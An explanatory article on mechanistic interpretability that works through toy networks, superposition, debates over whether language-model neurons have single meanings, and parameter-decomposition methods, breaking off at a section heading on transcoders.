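# Whether a trained network's weights can be read and edited as a specification of its behaviour

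## What reading weights as a specification would require

An artificial neural network is a computer program that runs on a large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, that nobody wrote by hand. An automatic procedure called training adjusts the weights on examples until the network performs its task, and after that they stay fixed. The language models behind today's chatbots are neural networks. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a 2026 Astral Codex Ten explainer, roughly estimates that a modern model has millions of neurons, its basic units, and trillions of connections between them, each with its own weight.

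Having a network's weights is enough to run it, but not to explain what it computes. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work that out from the network's internals. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes the field's aim as a complete specification of the computation, possibly as explicit as pseudocode, the informal program text that engineers write for one another. A specification here means a description whose parts people can read in any context, match to separate behaviours, and change with predictable results. Good source code comes close to that, but it is much less clear whether trained weights could.

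### Weights, activations and training

A neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. The network computes new activations for each input but uses the same weights every time. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's activations as its input. Without the nonlinear function, any stack of layers would be equivalent to multiplication by a single table of weights (a matrix), and the network could compute only weighted sums.

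Training usually starts from random weights. The network processes an example, and a formula called the loss measures how far its output is from the right one. For a language model, the examples are stretches of text and the right output is the next token (a word or a piece of one). The training program then uses calculus to find which small change to each weight would lower the loss, and makes that change. This procedure, called gradient descent, adjusts the weights only to lower the loss, so nothing in it favours a tidy arrangement.

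Nearly all language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) rewrites the transformer in a form that is easier to take apart. Each token enters as a vector, a list of numbers, and a running total called the residual stream carries it through the network. Every layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix and writes back by adding its own result, so at any point the stream is the original vector plus everything earlier layers have added. Attention layers consist of several heads, which copy information from one token's stream to another's. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers contain the neurons and work on each token separately. Because reading and writing are matrix operations, multiplying the output matrix of one layer by the input matrix of a later one gives the direct effect of the earlier layer on the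 later one, however many layers lie between them. Elhage and colleagues call the resulting numbers virtual weights.

### A network small enough to read

Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, two neurons and one output:

output = relu(x1 − x2) + relu(x2 − x1)

Neuron 1 has incoming weights of +1 and −1, neuron 2 has −1 and +1, and both have an outgoing weight of +1. Given the inputs x1 = 7 and x2 = 4, neuron 1 yields 3. Neuron 2's sum is −3, which the ReLU turns into 0, so the output is 3. If the inputs are swapped, neuron 1 yields 0, neuron 2 yields 3, and the output is again 3. The network computes the distance between two numbers, and a reader can see this from its six weights without running it. Each neuron also has a separate function, with neuron 1 measuring how far x1 lies above x2 and neuron 2 measuring how far x2 lies above x1.

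The reading also supports edits whose effects can be known without testing. Setting the outgoing weight of neuron 2 to zero makes the network output x1 − x2 when x1 is larger and zero otherwise. The output is still 3 for the inputs 7 and 4, but becomes 0 for 4 and 7. Setting that weight to −1 instead makes the network compute the signed difference x1 − x2.

Gradient descent can find such a solution by itself. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a small network with six neurons to output the absolute values of three inputs. For each input, the trained network had one neuron that responded to positive values and one that responded to negative values. The scale of each neuron's weights was arbitrary, since doubling its incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves the network's output unchanged.

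### The comparison with a compiled program

The case for trying to read billions of weights as a specification rests on a comparison with software. A compiler turns a programmer's source code into a binary file of machine instructions that hardly anyone can read directly, but reverse engineers can still work back from the binary to an understanding of the program. *Visualizing Weights* (2021), an article from an early series on circuits (sets of connected parts that together carry out one behaviour), likens a network's weights to compiled assembly instructions. Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* extends the comparison by matching the weights to the program binary, the network's architecture to the processor that runs it, the activations to the memory, and a neuron or other direction in the space of activations to a variable.

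Olah argues that the number of possible inputs to a network grows exponentially with their size, so nobody can understand the network by tabulating its responses. The same is true of an operating system, but engineers manage because its code is a finite description of what it does on all inputs. A network's weights are also a finite description, and could serve the same purpose if someone could understand them.

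A weight specifies only how strongly one activation affects another, so it means little to a reader who does not know what the activations represent, just as y = x + 5 means little without knowing what x and y stand for. Olah therefore holds that reading the weights depends on first splitting the activations into pieces that make sense separately. Each weight would then describe how one piece affects another. Compiled software mostly has such pieces already, since a byte of memory tends to hold one thing, partly because the hardware favours that layout. A network's nonlinear function similarly favours single neurons, which encourages meanings to line up with neurons but does not guarantee it.

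The comparison between a network's weights and a compiled binary fails in one respect, which Olah described in a talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*. Ordinary software goes from a design document to source code to a binary, while a network goes directly from a training objective to weights, with nothing like source code in between. Someone who reverse engineers a binary recovers variables that a programmer put there, but how much there is to recover from a network is an open question.

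### Three features in two dimensions

A feature is, roughly, a property of the input that the network represents, such as a dog's snout in a picture or the fact that a text is in French. In the distance network every quantity had a neuron to itself. Suppose instead that a network must store three features, A, B and C, in only two numbers. It can give each feature a direction in the plane, spaced 120 degrees apart:

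A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The network stores the features by multiplying each direction by its feature's strength and adding the results. To read a feature back, it multiplies the stored pair by that feature's direction, coordinate by coordinate, and sums. If only A is active, at strength 1, the store holds (1, 0). A then reads as 1, while B and C each read as −0.5 although neither is present. A ReLU turns both negative readings into zero, so the recovery is perfect. Recovery is worse when several features are active at once. With A and B both active at strength 1, the store holds (0.5, 0.87) and each reads as only 0.5. With all three active at strength 1, the directions cancel, so the store holds (0, 0) and every feature reads as 0.

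In this arrangement, called superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere. It is useful when features are sparse, meaning rarely active, because they then rarely interfere. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When they were rarely active, it stored the extra ones too, with some interference. For three equally important and equally rare features in two dimensions, the best arrangement is the triangle above. Networks can also compute in superposition. Computing the absolute values of 100 inputs without interference would take 200 neurons, but when the inputs were sparse enough, networks with 40 neurons learned useful approximations for more than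 40 inputs.

Language seems to have many sparse features. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models contain information about people, including some of the paper's authors, who presumably appear less than once in a million tokens.

Single coordinates are hard to interpret because, however one rotates the triangle, each responds to at least two of the three features. The first coordinate of the store, for example, goes up for A and down for both B and C. A neuron that responds to several seemingly unrelated things is called polysemantic. Editing a single coordinate therefore affects more than one feature. Setting the first coordinate to zero removes A, but it also lowers the readings for B and C, each active alone, from 1 to 0.75.

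The arithmetic of the triangle is beyond dispute, but its relevance to large networks is still open to question. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear which of their results would carry over to real networks. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata attributes the classic polysemantic neurons, which came from an image network, to faults in that network's architecture and to weak tools for studying it, rather than to superposition.

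### Three demands on a specification

The distance network meets three requirements that the triangle, read coordinate by coordinate, does not. The first is that the description of a part must hold in every context. Someone who had only tried the distance network on pairs with the larger number first would describe it as subtraction, and would be wrong about half of all pairs. Weights do not change with the input, so they look like good candidates for a description that always holds. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* starts from this hope of reading a network as one reads a program.

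*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* shows why a reader cannot assume that the largest weights are the most important. Its model has one layer, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. The virtual weights that lead directly from each token to each possible next token form a table of almost 17 million entries. Training cannot set these entries independently because they all pass through the same 256 dimensions. For the token "IN", the largest entry favours "utions" as the continuation, but "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text. This entry is an interference weight, a virtual weight that is useless or harmful and exists only because features share dimensions.

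Requiring separable parts, each with its own job, means deciding what counts as one job, which is harder than it sounds. Some researchers call any function of the input a feature. Olah objects that a "car or cat" detector would then qualify as readily as a car detector. He wants a definition that distinguishes the two, but admits that a satisfactory one is surprisingly hard to give. The parts themselves could be neurons, directions, or pieces of a weight matrix.

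Finally, an edit should have the effect that the reading predicted and leave the network's other behaviour unchanged. This requirement is partly independent of the other two. Someone might find by trial and error that changing a certain weight reliably has a certain effect, without knowing why. That would be useful for controlling the network, but it would not be evidence that the weights are readable.

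AI companies publish documents on how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. These are specifications in the ordinary sense, because people wrote them and anyone can read them and propose amendments. A company may use such a document in training, but the trained network does not run it, so deleting a sentence afterwards does not change the network's behaviour. The weights determine what the network does, but no one wrote them.

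### Testing a reading

Researchers commonly test what a part of a network does by ablation, which means removing the part or setting it to zero and seeing what changes. Zeroing the outgoing weight of neuron 2 was an ablation. In a language model the change is harder to see, because the output is a probability for every possible next token. KL divergence measures the change as a single number. It is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all tokens, where p is a token's original probability and q is its new one. Identical predictions give zero. If only two tokens are possible and the probability of one falls from 90% to 80%, the divergence is about 0.04. If it falls from 90% to 50%, the divergence is about 0.37.

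*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* uses both tools on single weights. An estimate of the KL divergence between the model's outputs with and without a weight measures how much the weight matters, and the change in loss after ablation shows whether it helps or harms the predictions. The link from "IN" to "utions" matters roughly a thousand times less than the strongest links from the same token, because other paths through the model outweigh it, and the little effect it has makes the predictions worse. These measurements are averages over a body of text, so a small average can hide a large change on some rare input.

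Matching outputs is also not enough to show that an explanation is right. The distance network computes both differences and discards the negative one. "It subtracts the smaller number from the larger" matches its output on every possible input, but no part of the network picks out the larger number. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes the computation that produces the output. Ablation can show whether an explanation is faithful. The account read from the weights predicts exactly what happens when neuron 2 is removed, while the explanation in terms of larger and smaller numbers gives no basis for predicting it.

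### Four views

Researchers disagree about how close real networks come to meeting these demands, and about what to do if they fall short. Cammarata holds that the ordinary neurons of modern networks are mostly readable as they are. *Paper Summary*, from Goodfire, the interpretability company where Cammarata works, holds that neurons are often the wrong parts to read. Its approach first splits the weight matrices into simple pieces that add up to the original, each of which the network needs only for particular inputs. Others would rather train networks to be readable from the start, for instance by forcing nearly all of their weights to be exactly zero. A fourth view builds on the truism, repeated in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, that engineers grow networks rather than construct them. It holds that weights resemble a genome more than a blueprint, and shape behaviour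 through so many shared effects that no tidy list of parts and their jobs exists.

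## The view that ordinary neurons are already readable

The simplest way to read a network is neuron by neuron. Finding the neurons doesn't require training a second system, and every weight in an MLP layer leads into or out of one. If most neurons have one meaning each, the network already meets Olah's condition for reading weights, which is that its activations make sense separately. For several years few researchers believed that most neurons had a single meaning, and their standard counterexample was a neuron that responded to both cats and cars.

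### Curves, cats and cars

InceptionV1 is an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014. In 2020 Olah, Cammarata and others tried to reverse engineer it neuron by neuron, and succeeded with some neurons. *Curve Detectors*, an article from that project, examines neurons that fire for curves in a particular orientation. The researchers classified images at every strength of activation, not just the strongest, and found that the weak responses were to near-curves such as edges and angles. They concluded that any second function would have to be rare.

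Neuron 4e:55, by contrast, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, according to the 2020 description quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*. AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons* gives the accepted interpretation that cats and cars, as far as anyone could tell, had no underlying feature in common, and that two unrelated features had ended up on one neuron.

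The connections around such neurons seemed to confirm this. According to *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, the 2020 researchers found a neuron for cars that was connected to many polysemantic ones. The network had apparently isolated cars and then mixed them with other things again. Superposition offered an explanation for this otherwise odd arrangement, because things that seldom appear in the same picture can share neurons with little interference.

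This was a serious obstacle to reading the weights, because a strong weight leading into a cat-and-car neuron could concern cats, cars or both. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes polysemantic neurons as a roadblock for the original project and uses a sparse autoencoder to try to get around them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. It split some of InceptionV1's polysemantic neurons into simpler features and revealed curve detectors that the study of single neurons had missed.

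### The attempt to label GPT-2 XL

In 2023 OpenAI tried to automatically label all 307,200 neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL, a project Cammarata had started. For each neuron, the researchers showed GPT-4 passages of text with the neuron's activation on each token, and GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responded to. They then had GPT-4 predict the activations from the explanation alone, and scored the explanation by how well the predictions matched the real values. A label such as "words about money" would score well only if the neuron fired on those words and not on others.

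The explanations captured more than half of the variance (the spread in a neuron's activations) for only 5,203 neurons, about 1.7% of the total. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that this was the most generous measure.

A low score can mean that the neuron responds to a mix of unrelated things, or that the explanation is poor. The experiment could not show which, but most of the field took its results as evidence that neurons are mixed. Cammarata came away pessimistic about interpretability, according to Hyperdimensional. In September 2026, Astral Codex Ten still described it as settled history that researchers had looked for a one-to-one mapping between neurons and concepts and quickly learned that nothing like it existed.

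### Cammarata's rereading

Goodfire published Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* on its website on 15 October 2026. Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o ‘pensamento’ da IA* (2026) notes that the essay separates observations from proposed explanations and from speculation, and presents the whole as a working hypothesis.

Cammarata had seen neuron 4e:55's grid of cat and car images hundreds of times without asking what one thing they might all show. Once he asked, he saw within seconds that it was a V shape. A cat's face narrows to a point, and so does the front of a car seen at an angle. The neuron also fires for fox faces, V-shaped flames, the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it does not fire for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, and that round shapes inhibit it.

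The pool table is better evidence than the cats, because "cats or cars" gives no reason to expect it. The dobermann also helps, since a neuron for animal faces should fire there. The cat legs in the 2020 description fit a V less obviously. On 30 October Cammarata revised the essay to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they have in common. This is a weaker claim than saying it detects only V shapes.

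Cammarata reports that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons that each detect a pose that cars, dogs and other objects can share. If so, these neurons may also explain the car neuron's puzzling connections. A car seen from a certain side is evidence for a certain pose, so a car neuron should feed many pose neurons, which will look polysemantic to anyone who describes them by listing objects.

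To explain neurons whose meanings have drifted further apart, Cammarata proposes a process called recursive generalisation. The example is a neuron in a language model that detected the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and later responded to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy" at all. Gradient descent could produce such a chain. A neuron that fires on "iy" also fires on "diy", so the network can start using it to predict what tends to follow "diy", such as text about shelves and paint. Much the same text follows "do it yourself", so a small change to the incoming weights that makes the neuron fire on the full phrase will lower the loss, and training makes that change. Each change slightly extends what the neuron already did, although its first and last meanings look unrelated.

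Superposition, by contrast, groups meanings that are unlike enough to seldom occur together. The resulting list is arbitrary, so a reader can only look the meanings up. When meanings grew out of one another, a reader who knows some of them has a chance of guessing the rest. Even then, the neuron does not quite have the single job that a specification requires of each part, because deleting it would affect both the letters and the phrase.

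The essay's most persuasive example may be one that thezvi quotes at length in *I Can See Everything*. Cammarata found a neuron in a frontier language model that fired mostly on "pr", but also on some strings in web addresses and some Bengali, and at first thought this was finally an arbitrary mixture. The strings were in Base64, a standard code that turns data into letters and digits, so that "price" becomes "cHJpY2U=". They decoded to "pr" words, and translating the Bengali also led back to "pr". This reading depends less on the observer's judgment than seeing a V shape does, because Base64 has only one correct decoding.

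### What the audits counted

Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL with current AI tools, examined a random sample of 500 neurons, and judged that about 70% of them have one main meaning. The sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, which is far too small to explain the difference from 1.7%. The explanations have improved, the test has become easier, or both.

The higher figure comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Cammarata estimates that a single main job describes about 90% of its neuron poles, although many of these also have minor secondary jobs close to the main one. About 7% do two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. The essay mentions similar results in models of up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, and leaves the details to a technical companion paper.

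A pole is the positive or negative end of a neuron's activity. The ReLU neurons of the distance network had only a positive pole because their activations never fell below zero, and activations in GPT-2 XL barely do. In Qwen3-32B, as in most recent language models, a neuron computes two weighted sums, passes one through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by the other. Its activation can therefore be strongly negative, which pushes the residual stream in the opposite direction from a positive activation.

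Describing a neuron's two poles separately is reasonable, but it makes the count more lenient. A neuron that responds to legal terms at one pole and cookery at the other counts as two poles with a single role each, although by the older standard it is one polysemantic neuron. If 90% of poles had a single role, and the two poles of a neuron were independent, 81% of neurons would have a single role at each pole, but some of those would still have two unrelated roles overall.

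Deciding what counts as a neuron's "main job" also takes judgement. In thezvi's summary of the claim, most neurons have one central concept with related things clustered around it, perhaps with small offshoots and some other use of low activations. The auditor has to decide how far an offshoot can be from the central concept and how weak an activation must be to be ignored. Head Topics reports that the Qwen figures depend on such thresholds.

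How a test treats weak activations could alone make a large difference to its result. A neuron might fire at strength 10 on one token in 10,000, always for the same concept, and at strength 0.5 on one token in ten, for various reasons. Its strongest examples would show a single role, but even an accurate description of that role would explain only about 31% of the variance in its activations. The neuron would pass an audit of main roles and fail a test that requires half the variance to be explained. Many neurons in GPT-2 XL could be like this, in which case the 1.7% and 70% figures would both be correct.

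thezvi warns for this reason against reading the news as a jump from 1.7% to 90%. Those two numbers come from different models, units and tests. The 70% at least concerns the same model as the 1.7%, but it still rests on a different criterion.

### Whether one meaning is too easy to find

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but thought Cammarata had defined a single-meaning neuron too loosely. Several of the essay's examples still looked polysemantic to him, and he did not think it significantly changed the big picture. He also worried about behaviour that depends on combinations of neurons, a problem that would remain even if every label were right. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, answered Cammarata with a parable and did not accept the essay's conclusions. Thezvi interpreted Yudkowsky as having become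 only slightly less pessimistic about AI.

Cammarata also has a professional stake, because Goodfire, which investors valued at $1.25 billion in February 2026, stands to gain if people believe that networks are readable. But Cammarata helped write the work that made polysemanticity famous, and now argues that its interpretation of the evidence was wrong. Neither fact is much evidence of whether the neurons are clean.

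Cammarata answers the charge of looseness by arguing that a neuron often seems polysemantic because the observer has not yet found the right description. A commenter on *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* imagines someone who has never heard of entropy studying a detector for it. The detector's reading goes up when a system gets warmer, and also when two separated gases mix. The observer concludes that the detector is polysemantic, although it measures a single quantity that physicists find indispensable. Cammarata's rule of thumb is to ask how one would describe a neuron without using groups of nouns.

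However, an ingenious observer can find unity where there is none. Hyperdimensional illustrates Cammarata's idea with an invented neuron that fires for seemingly unrelated things, including red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin. Italy manufactures or grows them all. The example is meant to support the essay, but it shows this danger too. Italy also produces shoes, spectacles and pasta, and if the neuron doesn't fire for those, "made in Italy" is the wrong description, however well it covers the original list. Almost any handful of objects has some property in common, and a description broad enough to include them will usually include many other things.

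A fair test has to penalise a description for what it wrongly includes as well as for what it leaves out. One person or AI model would write the description from some of the examples. Another would use it to predict the neuron's activation on new inputs, including ones that activate it weakly, and on near misses chosen to fit the description's wording. For 4e:55, these near misses might be a bare V on a white background and a cat's face in profile. The 2023 experiment had roughly this form. Its explanations may have been poor, but testing them by their predictions was a good idea.

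Fake neurons are needed to test how easily the auditor finds a "main job", because prediction alone does not show this. A researcher could splice together the examples of two unrelated neurons, or take a random mixture of many, and add these fakes to the audit unlabelled. The share of fakes that pass is the false positive rate. If 10% of them pass, and every single-purpose pole passes too, a measured 90% means that about 89% of poles really have one job. If half of the fakes pass, the true figure is 80%, and if four in five pass, it is only 50%. The 90% in the Qwen audit is hard to interpret without this rate.

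Other controls test the explanation more than the count. If recursive generalisation is right, copies of a network saved during training should show each new meaning developing from a neighbouring one. Retraining the network from different random weights would also help. If the packing is arbitrary, cats should be paired with cars in one run and with something else in the next, whereas a grouping based on shape should be more likely to recur.

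### Other evidence on neurons as units

Some months before the essay, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) provided independent support for using neurons in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. Researchers had turned to sparse autoencoders because they assumed neurons were too tangled to use. Arora and colleagues found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as those the autoencoders produce, and built a method for tracing circuits through them. This removes one of the main reasons for replacing neurons, but it does not show that each neuron has a single meaning, since a neuron in a small circuit for one task may belong to quite different circuits for others.

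*NeuronScope* (2026) offers evidence against this view. It assumes that many neurons in language models respond to several distinct patterns, and uses a group of AI agents to separate these patterns and describe each one. In three open models, these descriptions matched the neurons' activations better than those from earlier methods that explain a neuron in a single pass. But several descriptions can fit a neuron's activations more easily than one can, and agents that revise their work should improve on a first attempt, whether or not that assumption is true. The result is also compatible with Cammarata's view that a neuron may have a few grouped meanings. To settle the matter, someone would have to show that a neuron's separate patterns are no more alike than patterns from different neurons.

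### From neurons to the weights between them

The evidence so far mostly concerns what makes a neuron fire. Cammarata now places more emphasis on what the neuron does next. Hyperdimensional quotes a passage that describes neurons as less like nouns than like control flow, the part of a program that determines which instructions run. On this view, the useful question is what a neuron lets through and keeps out. The weights matter to this question because a neuron's outgoing weights determine its effect on the rest of the network.

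The weights can also be used to check loose descriptions of neurons. Cammarata compares interpretability to a jigsaw or a crossword, in which each solved piece limits what its neighbours can be, and expects this to be easier in large models because their neurons are narrower. If 4e:55 really detects V shapes, its strong incoming weights should come from neurons for slanted lines, edges and similar shapes, and a reader could confirm this without looking at photographs of cats. Cammarata concludes that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts that matter most. "Deception", for instance, may be too coarse a label for the pieces that contribute to it. Cammarata also hopes that studying neurons and their connections might be most of what the field needs, but calls this highly speculative.

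Giving each neuron a single meaning would not be enough to make the connections between neurons readable, however. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, which researchers observe in neurons, from superposition, which is a hypothesis about how networks represent features. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons but a residual stream of only 1,600 dimensions, which can hold at most 1,600 perpendicular directions. Even if every neuron had exactly one meaning, the directions in which they write would have to overlap, and a later neuron that reads one direction would pick up traces of others. The virtual weights between neurons would then include interference weights like the one from "IN" to "utions". Someone who had correctly labelled the neurons at both ends of a connection would still have to find out whether the weight between them does anything useful.

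## The view that weights must first be split into different parts

Parameter decomposition tries to split a network's weight matrices into simple pieces that each do a small, separate part of the network's work. Its main developers now work at Goodfire alongside Cammarata, so the same company is pursuing two rival views of which parts to read. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) were the first to apply the method to a whole language model.

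### What is wrong with the obvious parts

Bushnaq and colleagues object that neurons, attention heads and layers do not always correspond to single computations. The objection is strongest for attention layers. Several heads can share one computation, and Cammarata's audits did not cover these layers because they contain no neurons. The objection is weaker for MLP layers, where Arora and colleagues found that neurons are as sparse a set of parts as sparse autoencoder features.

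They also criticise methods that describe activations, such as sparse autoencoders and transcoders. A transcoder is a wider substitute for an MLP layer, trained to produce the original layer's output from the same input with only a few of its units, called latents, active at once. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent can also contribute to the output of later layers. People can often label the latents, but the transcoder has its own weights, and understanding those means understanding a different network with similar outputs. This does not show which of the original weights to change for a given effect, or whether the two networks' outputs will still be similar on unfamiliar text.

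Parameter decomposition keeps the original architecture. Any selection of its pieces adds up to a set of weights that the original network could run.

### Read and write directions

The method writes a weight matrix W as

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + U₃V₃ᵀ + …

where each U and each V is a vector. Given an input x, a piece multiplies V by x, coordinate by coordinate, and sums, which yields a single number. It then outputs that multiple of U. V is therefore called the piece's read direction, and U its write direction. A matrix of this form has rank one, the lowest rank a matrix can have without being all zeros. Bushnaq and colleagues call these pieces parameter subcomponents.

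The triangle of three features in two dimensions is a small example. The matrix that recovers A, B and C from the two stored numbers has the three features' directions as its rows. Splitting it by rows gives three rank-one pieces, each of which reads along one feature's direction and writes to one output. When only one feature is active, say A, the ReLU zeroes the other two readings, so removing the pieces for B and C, separately or together, wholly or partly, doesn't change the output.

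Splitting the same matrix by columns gives two rank-one pieces, one for each stored number, which also add up to the original. But when only B is active, the network needs both pieces. Removing the first weakens B's reading, just as zeroing the first coordinate did, and removing the second makes B and C both read 0.25. So a split can add up to the right matrix without being informative. The better split also has more pieces than the store has dimensions, which is how the method can separate features in superposition.

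### Four conditions on the parts

Bushnaq and colleagues require the parts to add up to the original weights, a condition they call parameter faithfulness. Gradient descent finds the parts, so their sum never quite matches the original weights. An extra part for each weight matrix holds the difference, which training keeps small.

The parts must also be minimal, meaning the network should need as few of them as possible on any input. A second network, the causal importance function, takes in the model's activations and gives every part a score between 0 and 1 at each token. The score is 1 if removing the part at that token would change the output and 0 if it would not. Training pushes the scores towards 0.

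Mechanistic faithfulness requires that one can remove the unimportant pieces in any combination. This is stricter than removing them all at once. Suppose two pieces push the output equally hard in opposite directions. Removing both changes nothing, but removing either one does, so both count as important. To test the condition, the researchers multiply each piece by a mask

m = g + (1 − g) × r

where g is its importance score and r is any number from 0 to 1. A piece with a score of 1 always stays at full strength, while a piece with a score of 0 can take any strength. They run the network on the masked weights and measure the KL divergence from its original predictions.

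Finally, each part must be simple, since otherwise the whole network could count as a single part. Limiting the pieces to rank one helps, but some early pieces still did two unrelated jobs, depending on whether the input pointed along the read direction or against it. The two poles of a neuron in Qwen3-32B raise the same problem. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore added a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of tokens n on which a piece matters, roughly as n × log₂(1 + n). The penalty is 25.4 for one piece that matters on eight tokens, but 18.6 in total for two pieces that each matter on four, so separating the jobs lowers it. They concede that this penalty is a stand-in, because nobody has a general measure of how simple a computation is.

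### From attributions to an adversary

The first version of the method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), appeared in early 2025. Each of its components was a complete set of weights for the network, so a thousand components took as much memory as a thousand networks. APD used attributions, which are estimates based on gradients, to judge which components an input relied on. These estimates can be misleading. For example, if an attention head already puts nearly all its attention on one token, slightly changing its input makes almost no difference, but removing that input might make a large one.

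*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) addressed both faults. Its method, SPD, uses rank-one pieces that each belong to a single matrix. In the largest matrices of the model described below, such a piece takes 3,840 numbers, compared with about 28 million for a full APD component. SPD also replaces the gradient estimates with real ablations, weakening the supposedly unimportant pieces by random amounts and checking the output. However, a mechanism that spans several matrices comes out in fragments, which researchers then have to group. Bushnaq and colleagues built a grouping procedure for the later method but rarely used it, because most pieces made sense separately.

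SPD had a further difficulty with language because it scored each piece from the activation at one token. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) gives the example "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager". SPD had to give both occurrences of "bank" the same importance, although the second probably matters more at "manager". The paper therefore made the scores depend on a token's position in the sequence.

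The newest version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), scores all the pieces with one transformer that takes the whole passage as input. Going by its published dimensions, this transformer has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. Researchers can check its scores by ablation, but a reader with only the pieces would not know which mattered on a given input.

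The main problem VPD fixes is that, with thousands of pieces, random ablations are unlikely to hit on the most harmful combination. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained on random ablations alone, a deliberate search could still find masks that made the network's predictions worse than chance. VPD therefore includes an adversary, an optimiser that uses gradients to choose the values of r that do the most damage. Training adjusts the pieces and their scores to limit that damage.

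### The lookup table

The argument for such a strict test uses the lookup table. Suppose someone makes a separate component for each training passage, so that the network running on that component alone gives exactly its original output for that passage. Each component has an importance of 1 on its own passage and 0 on all others. A last component, with an importance of 0 everywhere, makes up the difference between the sum of the others and the original weights.

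These components add up to the right weights, and each passage needs only one of them, which reproduces the output perfectly. But they can be made without looking inside the network, and they are just a table of memorised answers that would be useless for a new passage. Removing all the unimportant components at once does not reveal this, but removing only some of them does, because the remaining components from other passages add irrelevant weights and make the output wrong.

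The same requirement allows explanations to be combined. If one set of pieces explains how the network closes a bracket and another explains how it chooses a pronoun, a network running on both sets should still do both correctly. Otherwise, correct explanations of how the network handles single sentences could never add up to a description of the network, however many were collected.

Complete robustness would be too much to ask, however. If 100 inactive circuits each add noise of 0.01 to some quantity, half of them upwards and half downwards, the noise cancels. An adversary that removes the 50 negative contributions leaves a total of 0.5, which could change the output even though no circuit was doing anything useful. In evaluation, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the adversary use the same values of r for a whole batch of passages, so that it mostly finds faults that recur. They have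 not settled how much robustness is enough, but they suggest that a decomposition should withstand the removals someone might realistically make when studying or editing the model.

### A four-layer language model in 10,000 pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million weights on part of the Pile, a large collection of text. They used VPD to decompose 24 of its matrices, leaving out the ones that turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into predictions. The decomposition had room for 38,912 pieces and used 9,972. On average, 205 of those, or about 2%, matter at any one token.

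The pieces add up to almost the original model, with a loss of 2.72 compared with 2.71. The loss rises to 2.84 under random masks, and to 2.94 with only the pieces whose importance is above zero. The original model reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training, so the pieces marked as unimportant hold much of what it learned later.

The adversarial results are weaker. After 20 steps of search, the adversary finds masks that produce predictions with a KL divergence of 0.83 from the original ones, more than double the divergence for a fall from 90% to 50% in the two-token example. The divergence reaches 3.8 after 80 steps and 40 after 320. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces therefore matter a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues think a better decomposition could be substantially more robust.

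### Attention spread over several heads

The decomposition is most informative about attention. In each head, the current token produces a vector called a query, and it and every earlier token produce a key. The head attends most to the tokens whose keys best match the query. A value matrix and an output matrix then determine what information the head copies from them. Since the query and key matrices are both sums of rank-one pieces, the attention score is a sum over pairs of pieces. Leaving aside an adjustment for distance, each pair contributes

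(V_Q · x_now) × (U_Q · U_K) × (V_K · x_earlier)

The outer factors measure how well each of the two tokens matches its piece's read direction. The middle factor depends only on the weights, so a reader can look for strong pairs before running the model.

The strongest such pair in the second layer produces attention to recent tokens, and both of its pieces matter on more than 96% of tokens. The two pieces have substantial weights in several heads. Removing the query piece greatly reduces attention to recent tokens in every head that had much of it, while removing any other query piece has no noticeable effect on this behaviour. Under the usual method of inspecting heads, one head in this layer stands out as the one that attends to the previous token, so someone who treated heads as the parts would have credited it with a computation that several heads share.

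The same query piece also pairs with a key piece for punctuation, brackets and line breaks, which matters on 16% of tokens. Together they direct attention to the last boundary in the text. In a third example, a query piece responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It usually matters only after words like "it" or "there", because its strongest partners are key pieces for those words. The pair often connects a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence, so labelling it a detector of phrases like "it is" would be plausible but would describe the weights poorly.

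### Comparison with transcoders

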